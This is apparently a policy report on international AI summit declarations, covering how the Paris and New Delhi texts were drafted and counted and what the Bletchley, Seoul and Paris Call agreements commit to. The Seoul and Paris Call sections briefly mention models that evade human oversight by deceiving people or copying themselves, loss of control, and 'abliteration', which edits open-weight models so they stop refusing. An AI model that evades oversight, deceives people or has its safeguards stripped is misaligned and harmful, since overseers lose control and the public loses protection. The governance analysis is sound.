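The second note names Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India as the founders of the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", a scheme to support shared data, models and computing power. In the body, the signatories report only that "founding members" have launched it. Without the list, a reader could take every signatory for a founder, and perhaps for a future donor. Italy had a similar concern. According to the Council of the European Union, Italy voted for the text but put on record that it would decide later whether to join the platform, because there were "not enough details". Italy is not among the listed founders. There is no sign that the note was a response to Italy, but it protects any government that supports the text without having decided to join.

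The third note ties "multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, which the United Nations held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. "Multistakeholder" means that companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments, and governments disagree about how much influence the others should have. At Tunis they agreed on a compromise for the internet, under which everybody has a role but authority over public policy is "the sovereign right of States". The note gives a government that distrusts power-sharing a meaning that it accepted twenty years ago. This protection is incomplete because the note is attached to only one of the word's three uses in the statement.

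After issuing the press copy, France added a fourth note listing the members of the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a set of principles on development and climate finance that came out of a summit Macron hosted in June 2023. In the declaration's first paragraph, the signatories identify their priorities "in line with" that pact, which some of them had never joined. Those signatories can use the list to show that they are not members, but they still signed a sentence in which "we" act in line with the pact.

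These notes are a smaller version of the method the G20 used at Hamburg, where a paragraph recorded one member's separate position on climate. Unlike that paragraph, the Paris notes name no dissenter. They identify nine countries as founders of a platform, but not the governments that wanted this clarification.

### The words the United States objected to

None of the notes dealt with the American objections. The United States objected to passages calling for "sustainable" and "inclusive" use of AI, according to a Politico report cited in heise online's *AI summit in Paris*. International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance*, written from the summit on its last day, similarly reported that the drafts' language on safety, inclusion and sustainability sounded to the American delegation like the overregulation Trump had promised to rein in.

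"Inclusive" and "sustainable" were hard to remove because both words are in the statement's title. "Sustainable" also occurs five times in the body and "inclusive" four times, and making AI sustainable is one of the six priorities. France could have cut some of these uses, but fully satisfying the objection would have meant renaming the statement and dropping part of its programme. A footnote could hardly have helped either, because it can limit who is bound by a passage or what the passage covers, but does little for a government that dislikes the theme of the whole document.

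France also had little time to negotiate with the new US administration. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, six days after EU officials discussed a first draft and three weeks before the summit. The Commission passed on the final version on 4 February, so the administration had about two weeks to ask for changes.

The leak made the dispute public before the leaders arrived. Transformer asked whether the new US administration would sign, and Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told the publication that signing would not be in American interests. Other critics wanted a stronger text. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI complained that it contained no action on AI risk, and Transformer noted that the thresholds pledge from Seoul was missing. France did not change the text to satisfy either side. International Intrigue reported that Macron's team was playing down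 the declaration on the last day.

### New Delhi: changing the words early

India had a year to study what had happened in Paris. It knew it had to win back the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris text. China had signed at both Bletchley and Paris.

Preparation began in seven working groups, on human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and social good. The declaration has a chapter for each. Every chapter ends by acknowledging a voluntary initiative, such as a charter, a playbook, a set of principles or an online platform. This made negotiation easier, because a government that disliked the details of a charter was only taking note of it and did not have to amend it.

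India's host team presumably led the drafting, although the officials who wrote the first draft have not been publicly named. Consultation with the EU started late. The Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is dated 15 January, about a month before the summit. On 10 February the Council sent member governments a draft marked "revised". Three days later they received the version for approval, in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), with the same wording.

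The declaration that the Embassy of India in Belgrade published differs from the February drafts only in corrections such as "we will work to foster" for "we will work to fostering", and no commitment changed. India had therefore made any concessions to the United States in the text by 10 February.

The declaration's vocabulary offers clues to how it was negotiated. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) note in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, that the word "safety" is missing. So are "inclusive" and "sustainable", which reportedly put off the Americans in Paris. The declaration also omits "human rights", "gender equality" and "governance", which all appear in the fourth paragraph of the Paris Statement.

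Some of this might reflect India's own priorities, since it wanted a summit on spreading the use of AI and had little interest in repeating Bletchley. Those priorities explain two of the chapter titles less well. The working group called "Safe and Trusted AI" became a chapter called "Secure and Trusted AI", and the group on inclusion became a chapter on "Access for Social Empowerment". India had chosen the original words itself, so somebody seems to have persuaded it to change them.

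"Secure" was a shrewd replacement because Britain and the United States could both sign a chapter on security without going back to "safety", a word they had just dropped. Singh and colleagues recount that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after the Paris summit, and that the United States took "safety" out of the name of its own institute that June.

The remaining text requires nothing that Washington or Beijing would find hard to accept. Signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies "that enable innovation". They promise to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", a principle China has long pressed in talks on internet governance. At the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", as The Daily Tribune's *AI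 summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* reported, but his government still endorsed the declaration.

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that American support after the refusal in Paris showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", as Free Malaysia Today reported in *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Her inference goes a little too far, because a government can sign a text that is merely harmless and serves no one in particular. But she was right that a signature is evidence about the text's wording as well as about the government that signed it.

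Persuasion also took place outside the negotiations over the text. During the summit, the United States and India issued a separate declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to The Daily Tribune. This suggests that the United States had more reasons to please its host in New Delhi than in Paris, though nobody has shown that the deal was a condition of the American signature.

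India spent the last days of the summit collecting signatures. On Friday 20 February, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that more than 70 governments had signed and that visiting ministers were still in discussions with his team. "All the major countries have already signed," he added, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The wording was settled, but the government held back the declaration until Saturday to gather more signatures.

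### Whether an opt-in text lets a host say no

No government can block an opt-in declaration, so a host should be able to reject a bad amendment and let the government that proposed it decline to sign. The Paris summit fits this account. The United States reportedly wanted certain words removed, France kept them, and dozens of other governments signed. Under consensus rules, France would have had to remove the words or abandon the declaration.

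The New Delhi declaration took the same form, and India, as host, had the same right to refuse changes. But India badly wanted an American signature, so this right was of little use to it. The words that had caused trouble in Paris were gone before the EU saw the revised draft.

Hosts have good reason to want an American signature, since most of the leading AI companies are American. One major power's refusal to sign can also lead another to refuse. Heise online cited reports that London saw little sense in a joint declaration without the Americans, and Bradley had advised Britain before the summit to consider staying out if the United States did. In negotiating for the American signature, France may therefore have been negotiating for the British one as well.

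Consensus rules protect small states as much as large ones, but in an opt-in negotiation a government's influence depends on how much the host wants its signature. If a small island state refuses to sign, the host loses one name among eighty or ninety, whereas a refusal by the United States may also lose it the favourable headlines it wants. Opt-in signature therefore weakens small governments, while the largest keep much of their power.

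The two summits are hard to compare directly because India had a year to adapt to the Trump administration and France had three weeks. India may also have cared less about the words it gave up than France did about "sustainable", since the French government had built a strand of the summit around it. A more patient French team might have found a compromise, but India might also have lost the US signature if its team had been as rushed.

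Outsiders could see the result of France's refusal at once, because two well-known names were missing from the declaration. India's concessions don't show in the list of names, so outsiders have to compare the declaration with earlier texts, or with the names of India's own working groups, to notice that anything was removed. A host that cares about its reputation therefore has an incentive to give way early and in private.

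### Preparations for Geneva

Switzerland is asking who is likely to oppose the declaration well before it has a text. On 1 April 2026, nearly fifteen months before the Geneva summit, it opened the discussion of what the summit should produce with a workshop at a conference in Zurich. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, hosted the workshop at the government's invitation and reported that 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society took part (ICT4Peace, 2026). Two ambassadors led it: Markus Reubi, who runs the summit project at the foreign ministry, and Thomas Schneider of the Federal Office of Communications, who earlier chaired the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty.

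One of their five questions was about allies and "potential opponents" of particular political goals, and how likely each goal was to win support. In Paris, the equivalent question received serious attention only after the draft had leaked. Asking it first could help the Swiss avoid a public refusal, but it could also lead them to drop a goal before anyone has had to argue against it.

The participants wanted declarations to get less attention. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), which the organisers prepared for a meeting in Bern on 13 April, combines the workshop's results with 52 substantive written submissions. It reports "clear frustration" with summits that produce principles and no implementation. Contributors asked for things people could use afterwards, such as audit templates, toolkits for regulators and AI literacy courses. The organisers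 advised against attempting a universal treaty and recommended a small number of practical products with a way to follow them up.

The consultation's respondents were self-selected, many had a stake in Swiss research or business, and foreign governments may want something else. Still, the advice would change the negotiators' job. A government can adopt an audit template without signing anything, so a host that offers one has less need to give up wording to win a prominent signatory. That option isn't available for the harder subjects on the contributors' list, including military AI and surveillance. If the Swiss want governments to take a position on those, Gianotti and her colleagues will have to negotiate a text and decide how much of it they are willing to lose to get the United States and China to sign.

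## Opening the text for signature and counting the names

Once the wording is final, the host collects names and decides who may sign, what counts as signing, when to publish the list and whether to add to it later. No host seems to have published rules for this, so the evidence comes from the lists, the drafts and officials' remarks to reporters. Journalists reported between 57 and 64 signatories for Paris and between 86 and 91 for New Delhi, and most of these figures matched the number of names on one of the lists at some point.

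### Who may sign

The Paris Statement opens in the name of "participants", who include companies and campaigners as well as governments. On the last day of the summit, 11 February 2025, the Élysée issued a list of 73 numbered signatories. It lists countries first, then 15 organisations, including the United Nations, the OECD, the university Sciences Po, a consumer lobby and one company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download.

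France then issued a corrected list with the same date, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The list is headed "Pays signataires" (signatory countries) and keeps only two organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Neither release includes a reason why the other thirteen were removed. Perhaps they had never agreed to sign, or officials thought a university seemed out of place on a list of states. Companies and governments both signed a later text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026.

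India, by contrast, slightly broadened its list of endorsers. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026 had space only for "Endorsing countries". By publication, Indian officials had added international organisations to the heading, and two are listed: the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances small-scale farming.

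India also dropped the draft's blank for the number of countries, so it could add names without changing the text. France had filled a similar blank with "over 100 countries", the number represented at the summit, and some readers took this for the number of signatories.

It is less clear whether a government must attend to sign. Both texts are written on behalf of participants who "gathered" in the host city on particular dates, so a government that adds its name weeks later endorses a statement that it was there. When India announced its late signatories, it did not say whether they had sent delegations.

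### What counts as signing

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said countries had signed the declaration, while his ministry wrote that they had "endorsed" or "joined" it. In practice, all three words seem to mean that a government told the host it agreed to the declaration.

The EU's endorsement of the Paris Statement is the best documented. A vote by member governments allowed the Commission to endorse the text "on behalf of the Union", but the record from the Council of the European Union does not show how the Commission then informed the French. It probably sent an email, though a letter or a phone call would also have worked.

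The mistakes in the first Paris list also suggest that somebody typed it up from separate replies. Estonia appears twice, at numbers 15 and 16, and Cambodia is missing. "The Netherlands" comes between Thailand and the UAE, as it would if a spreadsheet had sorted it under T, and governments signing a single page in turn are unlikely to have produced that order.

### How long the list stays open, and who keeps it

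Neither declaration has a closing date for signatures. On the last day in Paris, the Élysée said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). India accepted new names for at least several days and probably longer. Keeping the list open takes the host almost no effort and lets a government that refused at the summit sign later.

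A treaty normally has a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the original and notifies the other parties when a state joins. At the AI summits, press offices and ministries do this work less carefully. The Élysée's press service issued two different lists under the same date. On 24 February 2026, India's government announced three late signatories and said its press release of 21 February "stands updated" to include them, so a release dated 21 February now includes countries that had not signed by that day (World Trade Scanner, *Signatories Rise to 91 as More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

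### Holding back the New Delhi declaration

India delayed publication by a day to gather more signatures. On Friday 20 February, when the declaration had more than 70, Vaishnaw told reporters he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said, according to the South African broadcaster eNCA.

The number of signatories kept rising on Saturday. Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by US, 79 other countries* (2026) appeared shortly before one o'clock, before anyone outside the participating governments had an official copy of the final text. News On AIR, the state broadcaster, announced the declaration's adoption with 88 signatories at 9:15 that evening in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Of these, 86 were countries, so about six countries joined that afternoon. The wording had barely changed since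 10 February, which supports Vaishnaw's explanation that India was waiting for signatures rather than still negotiating.

Vaishnaw also pointed out that the previous declaration had about 60 signatories, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026). India had not yet released the text of the new declaration, so journalists could report how many governments supported it but not its contents.

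### Reconciling the totals

Most of the conflicting figures come from seven lists or announcements.

| Summit | List or announcement | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | First Élysée list, 11 February 2025 | 57 (numbered as 58) | 15 | 72 (numbered as 73) |
| Paris | Corrected Élysée list, same date | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| Paris | Later official copy | 61 | 2 | 63 |
| New Delhi | First announcement, 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 |
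| New Delhi | Copy from the Indian embassy in Belgrade | 87 | 2 | 89 |
| New Delhi | IT ministry announcement, 24 February 2026 | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| New Delhi | Foreign ministry list, as of 31 May 2026 | 90 | 2 | 92 |

The first Paris list numbered 58 countries but included Estonia twice, which led to two of the reported figures. South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) followed the numbering and gave 58 countries and 15 institutions. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, gave 57 states, which is correct if Estonia counts once. In the corrected list, France removed the second Estonia and added Cambodia, so the numbering still ended at 58, and anyone who checked only that number would have missed both changes.

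Later signatures explain the higher figures. Computer Weekly's *UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement* reported 61 countries. The environmental news site Climate Action reported 63 signatories (61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission). Its breakdown matches the later official copy and shows a net gain of three countries over the corrected list.

Two other figures for Paris match no known list. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 "countries and regional blocs". Taken literally, this would mean 59 countries and two blocs, so the figure probably refers to the 61 countries alone. *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, from HRD, a magazine for human resources managers, gives 60 signatories in one paragraph and 64 in another.

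The New Delhi total rose after publication as more countries joined. Daily Sabah reported 86 countries and two organisations on the day of publication. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, when the IT ministry announced a total of 91 countries and organisations (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The latest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), adds Colombia.

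The figure 89 refers to two different counts. The Embassy of India in Belgrade published 89 names, 87 of them countries, because its copy includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which is the ministry's total of 91 without IFAD. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM correctly gave 89 countries and two organisations, but wrote that they had all signed on Saturday 21 February, when the number of countries was 86.

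### Errors in counting

The most common mistake is to count organisations as countries. India's phrase "88 countries and international organisations" was accurate but easy to shorten. News On AIR, for example, used it once and then wrote about what "these countries" had agreed.

The EU is especially hard to count because all 27 of its members are on both summits' lists under their own names. In the first Paris list, France described one signatory as "European Commission (and the 27 member states)". Counting those 27 again would wrongly raise the number of countries from 57 to 84. But leaving the EU out would also be a mistake, since it passes its own AI laws and had to decide separately to endorse the text. The simplest solution is to count it as an organisation. In *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, similarly separated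 the EU from the countries when he announced that Australia had signed "alongside the EU and 27 countries". That makes 28 countries and the EU, which others give as a total of 29.

Some readers confuse attending a summit with agreeing to its declaration. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that around a hundred countries had called for greater coordination of AI governance. That is close to the number of countries represented at the summit, but well above the number that signed the declaration.

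Comparing an early list with a late one can exaggerate or hide a change. New Delhi had 28 more countries than Paris in the first accurate lists (86 against 58) and 29 more in the latest lists (90 against 61). Comparing the early Paris list with the late New Delhi one gives a difference of 32, and the reverse gives 25. The error matters little here because New Delhi attracted many more countries in every comparison, but it could easily reverse the result for two summits with similar totals. Even comparing the first lists slightly favours India, because it waited an extra day before publishing.

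Comparisons between summits should also account for how many countries attended. CSIS called the Paris declaration the most inclusive so far because it had more signatories than Bletchley's 29 or Seoul's 11, but the Seoul figure leaves out the larger group of countries behind the Ministerial Statement. According to CSIS, Britain limited Bletchley to 100 people representing 30 countries, and nearly all of those countries are on the declaration's list. France had participants from more than 100 countries, and at most about 60 percent of those countries signed. The Bletchley declaration therefore had the support of a larger share of the countries present.

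That percentage is rough because France counted the countries its participants came from, and some of those participants worked for companies or campaign groups. The number of government delegations may have been lower. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, mentions "over 90 other countries", but that doesn't settle how many governments sent delegations.

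### Why a larger total isn't deeper agreement

World Trade Scanner wrote that the growing number of endorsements in New Delhi reflected "growing international consensus on collaborative, inclusive, and responsible AI governance". Neither "inclusive" nor "governance" appears in the declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Colombia endorsed the declaration after its text was finished, so they added to the number of countries supporting it but could not have deepened the consensus.

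India's declaration drew a partly different group of countries from France's. Seven of the 58 countries on the corrected Paris list are missing from India's latest list: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Another 39 countries are on India's list but not on that Paris list, for a net increase of 32. The 51 countries on both lists endorsed two texts with different priorities.

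A total also gives every country the same weight, so the American signature counts as much as Liechtenstein's. Nolan reported that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. China signed in Paris and both countries signed in New Delhi, so the American signature probably mattered more to the declaration's reach than the other 38 additions combined.

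### How to report a count

Hosts could prevent many of these errors by separating the names. Germany's development ministry, the BMZ, did this for a declaration outside the AI summits in *Endorsement list Amman-Berlin Declaration* (2025). The countries end at number 71, and a new heading introduces 17 regional organisations and UN bodies. Until AI summit hosts do the same, anyone who reports a count can follow four steps:

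1. Give the date of the list, which may differ from the date of the summit or of the press release.
2. Name the source, preferably the host's latest list, and keep a copy in case the host changes it.
3. Count the names instead of relying on the numbering, remove duplicates, and give countries and organisations separately, with the EU among the organisations.
4. Add the number of governments that took part. If the host has published only a looser figure, such as the number of countries represented, describe it as that.

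Counted this way, the Élysée's corrected list for Paris, dated 11 February 2025, has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. A later official copy has 61 countries and the same two organisations. Participants came from more than 100 countries, though not all participants represented governments. For New Delhi, the Indian foreign ministry's list as of 31 May 2026 has 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. The declaration does not state how many governments took part.

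## Agreeing more among fewer governments

A host usually gets the most signatures by asking for little. Some governments have also made more specific promises in smaller groups, as on the second day at Bletchley, at Seoul, and in the Paris Call of November 2026. Companies were involved each time, because a government can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

### Bletchley: the statement on safety testing

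China was one of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, but it was not part of the smaller group that met the next day. That group consisted of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU, together with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral AI was French, and the other nine were American or American-owned.

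Sunak's closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), attributed the declaration to "every single nation represented at this summit" and the agreement on testing to "like-minded governments and AI companies". Having two separate agreements let him cite the declaration as proof that inviting China had worked, while keeping China out of a discussion about who should examine American models before their release.

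The UK government issued the smaller group's statement as a "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", so it was reporting what the others had "recognised" and "acknowledged".

Until then, companies had mostly tested their own models. The participants now accepted that governments should make sure outsiders test them too, before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety. Each government would be responsible for models developed in its own country and would share the test results with other countries in which the model was due for release, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Governments also planned to invest in their own testing capability "depending on their circumstances", to exchange staff, and to develop shared standards "in due course". For several of these tasks they wrote that they "will plan to" do them, which commits them to even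 less than "plan to" would.

No company expressly promised in the statement to let a government test a model before release. That promise, the most valuable of the day, appeared instead in the host's account of the deal. Sunak announced in his speech that governments and companies would test new models together before release, and he welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models.

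The other governments' reactions were mixed. A UK Government (2023) press release called the agreement a "ground-breaking plan" but also quoted Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warning that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of Britain's new AI Safety Institute. Singapore agreed to work with Britain on tools for evaluating models.

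Britain gave itself the only precise task. Its new institute was to build an evaluation process in time to assess the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

### What the testing statement produced

In February 2024 the institute reported that it had begun testing advanced systems before their deployment, according to Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024). But Politico later reported that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given the institute access to its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The AI Safety Newsletter relayed this report and concluded that the commitments seemed to have fallen through. It noted that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment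 testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

Outsiders could not easily check the report, because companies and institutes keep arrangements for unreleased models confidential. If the report was right, the companies had broken the promise in Sunak's speech but arguably not the statement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said at the time that companies could not go through separate tests in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. This position suited Meta, but it was consistent with the statement, in which each government took responsibility for models developed in its own country. Most of the companies were American, so the statement, read literally, implied that the American institute would do most of the testing.

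Cooperation improved later. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the end of 2025, the British institute, now the AI Security Institute, had evaluated more than 30 leading models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It wrote in a review of its work that developers "continue to work with us". In 2026, according to its blog, it tested the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate dangerous capabilities and test safeguards.

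The figure of 30 models doesn't show how many tests took place before release, or whether any company changed a model as a result. The institute shared its findings mainly within government and with the companies. Its first public overview of the results was published on 18 December 2025, more than two years after Bletchley, according to the UK Government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). Until then, people in countries where the models were on sale had no general picture of the results.

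It is also unclear how much of this work resulted from the statement. Sunak had already decided to set up the institute, so its creation adds little depth, as Downs and his colleagues used the term. The statement could have added most by securing access for the institute and getting governments to share results, but its wording was vaguest on these points. Still, the session probably helped, because the institute would have had a harder time asking for access six months later if no developers had been on record as supporting outside tests.

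### Seoul: three groups, three kinds of promise

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced separate agreements among leaders, ministers and companies.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Support for safety institutes and closer cooperation |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the declaration | 21 May | The same leaders | An international network for the science of AI safety |
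| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | Safety frameworks, published before the Paris summit |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries, and the EU | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU backed the testing statement. Six months later, leaders representing the same group issued the Seoul Declaration, the main declaration of the next summit.

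In the annex, the leaders stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for research on AI safety. They said this "may include" steps such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and creating joint evaluations. The wording is tentative, but several of the governments already had institutes or were setting them up, and the institutes' staff had a reason to meet. The network first met in San Francisco that November. It still exists as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without the word "safety". The signatories of the Paris Call gave it a role in making test results easier to compare.

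The ministers' group was almost as large as the whole Bletchley summit. Compared with the Bletchley Declaration's signatories, it added Mexico and New Zealand and lost Brazil, China and Ireland. China's representatives attended in person and joined the safety discussions, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China is not on the list of signatories. At least one Chinese company signed the company commitments.

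At Seoul, the larger group of ministers made more specific promises than the eleven leaders did, the opposite of what the theory of breadth and depth would suggest. The leaders mostly supported work that was already under way, while the ministers took on a new task. The ministers may have found this task easy to accept because they only had to agree to look for thresholds and would have to argue later about where to set them.

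### The thresholds pledge, clause by clause

The thresholds pledge is a single four-part sentence near the end of the Ministerial Statement, which the Australian government published with the other Seoul texts.

1. **Who would do the work.** The ministers "plan to collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia". They did not name a lead government, an institute or a working group. Elsewhere in the statement they gave safety institutes the tasks of sharing evaluation datasets and helping to write testing guidelines, but not the task of proposing thresholds.
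2. **What they would identify.** They wanted the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". This means judging the danger of a model as it would be without safeguards. A model above the threshold might still be safe enough to release if its safeguards worked, so crossing it would not amount to a ban.
3. **What they would define.** They also wanted to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. This is a separate job from setting a threshold. A capability is something a model can do, such as helping someone make a pathogen, whereas the level of risk also depends on who can use the model and how.
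4. **When.** They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit, which was less than nine months away. They did not promise to adopt the proposals, or even to publish them.

The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. One was a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by bypassing its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. Neither example covers cyberattacks, which the signatories of the Paris Call put among the main risks two years later.

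These examples are useful, but they don't specify how much help counts as "meaningful", which is the hardest part of setting a threshold. Even a chemistry textbook would help a poisoner a little. Governments could compare what novices achieve with and without a model, but they would still have to choose how large a difference would worry them and agree on how confident the testers should be. The ministers listed relevant factors, including a model's propensities, the strength of its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and its reach, but did not explain how to combine them.

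The governments also did not agree on what they would do once a model crossed the threshold. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, was clearer about the companies' role, which she described as "establishing thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". She said countries aimed to set the thresholds where risks become severe.

The British press release also made the pledge sound firmer than it was. It said that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks" and had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. In the statement itself, ministers set out a plan to collaborate and an ambition to have proposals.

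### What became of the thresholds

No one with a clear duty to carry out the pledge stayed in charge of the process for long. Britain and South Korea's role as co-chairs ended with the Seoul summit. Donelan had promised that Britain would keep leading the work, but her party lost power six weeks later. France, the next host, had other priorities. The United States also had a new administration by the time leaders arrived in Paris in February 2025.

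France put nothing about thresholds in the Paris Statement. Most of the governments that signed in Paris had not joined the ministers' promise in Seoul, and they may have seen no reason to report on it.

Other bodies approached the question in different ways. In the summer of 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. EU governments gave the act its final approval on the day the Seoul summit opened, so this threshold did not come from the pledge. Under the act's code of practice, published in July 2025, companies define their own tiers of risk. A California law of September 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of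 more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Europe's legal threshold is based on computing power, California's on casualties and financial losses, and the companies' own mostly on capabilities. A model could easily cross one and stay below the others. The Seoul ministers had hoped to agree on common thresholds instead.

The Paris Call also suggests that the governments had not yet agreed on thresholds. Its signatories listed earlier work that had prepared the ground for cooperation, including the companies' commitments from Seoul but not the Ministerial Statement. Five of the nine governments on the Dutch list of signatories (Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) had made the thresholds pledge themselves. If they had agreed on a set of thresholds by then, they would probably have mentioned it in a text about a common framework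 for managing frontier risks. Officials may still have drafted proposals in private, which is all that the ministers had said they hoped to do.

The companies' half of the Seoul arrangement is a helpful comparison because it had the same summit, subject and deadline. Each company that didn't already have a safety framework had to publish one setting out how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. Some of the 16 companies did less, and a company that writes its own thresholds can choose ones that suit it. But journalists and campaigners could check each company's website on the day of the deadline and name any that had published nothing. They couldn't check on the ministers this way, because none of the 27 countries was individually late.

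### The Paris Call: three commitments

President Macron hosted the Paris Call meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Like a subset statement, the Paris Call let a small group go into more detail than a whole summit would, though it is not strictly one because the meeting had no broader declaration.

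The signatories made three main commitments, which appear in full in the copy from the Government of the Netherlands.

Policymakers, researchers and developers are to build on existing frameworks to create a common one for evaluation and risk management, with shared technical standards and tests that keep pace with the models. They will focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a new public repository. This is the most concrete of the shared tasks because people will be able to check whether the repository exists.

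**Responsibility and accountability.** The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with oversight by national authorities and independent third-party evaluation. Policymakers recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Most of the developers' duties also fall under this heading.

**Information sharing, reporting and early warning.** The signatories want rapid alerts about serious incidents and a common way to classify them. Policymakers commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. However, the signatories only see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents.

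The developers accepted duties of very different strength.

| Subject | What developers agreed to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | To disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models | No date or format |
| Outside evaluation | To support tests by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements" |
| Shutdown | To build fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model, including during training and internal use | Only operations within the developer's control |
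| Removal of safeguards | To acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it | No specific action |
| Internal governance | To work on a clear structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight | Companies judge what is adequate |

The duty to build shutdown mechanisms is the firmest. It covers unreleased models, which the Bletchley group mostly left aside when it focused on testing around deployment. But a developer can't shut down copies that other people run, which is a large gap for signatories that release open-weight models, since anyone can download them. Users can also edit an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, a technique known as abliteration. The row on safeguards covers this problem, but the developers did not agree to do anything specific about it.

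The clause on outside evaluation looks much weaker. A company that already allows some outside tests can cite them and change nothing, in which case its promise has no depth.

### No shared limits

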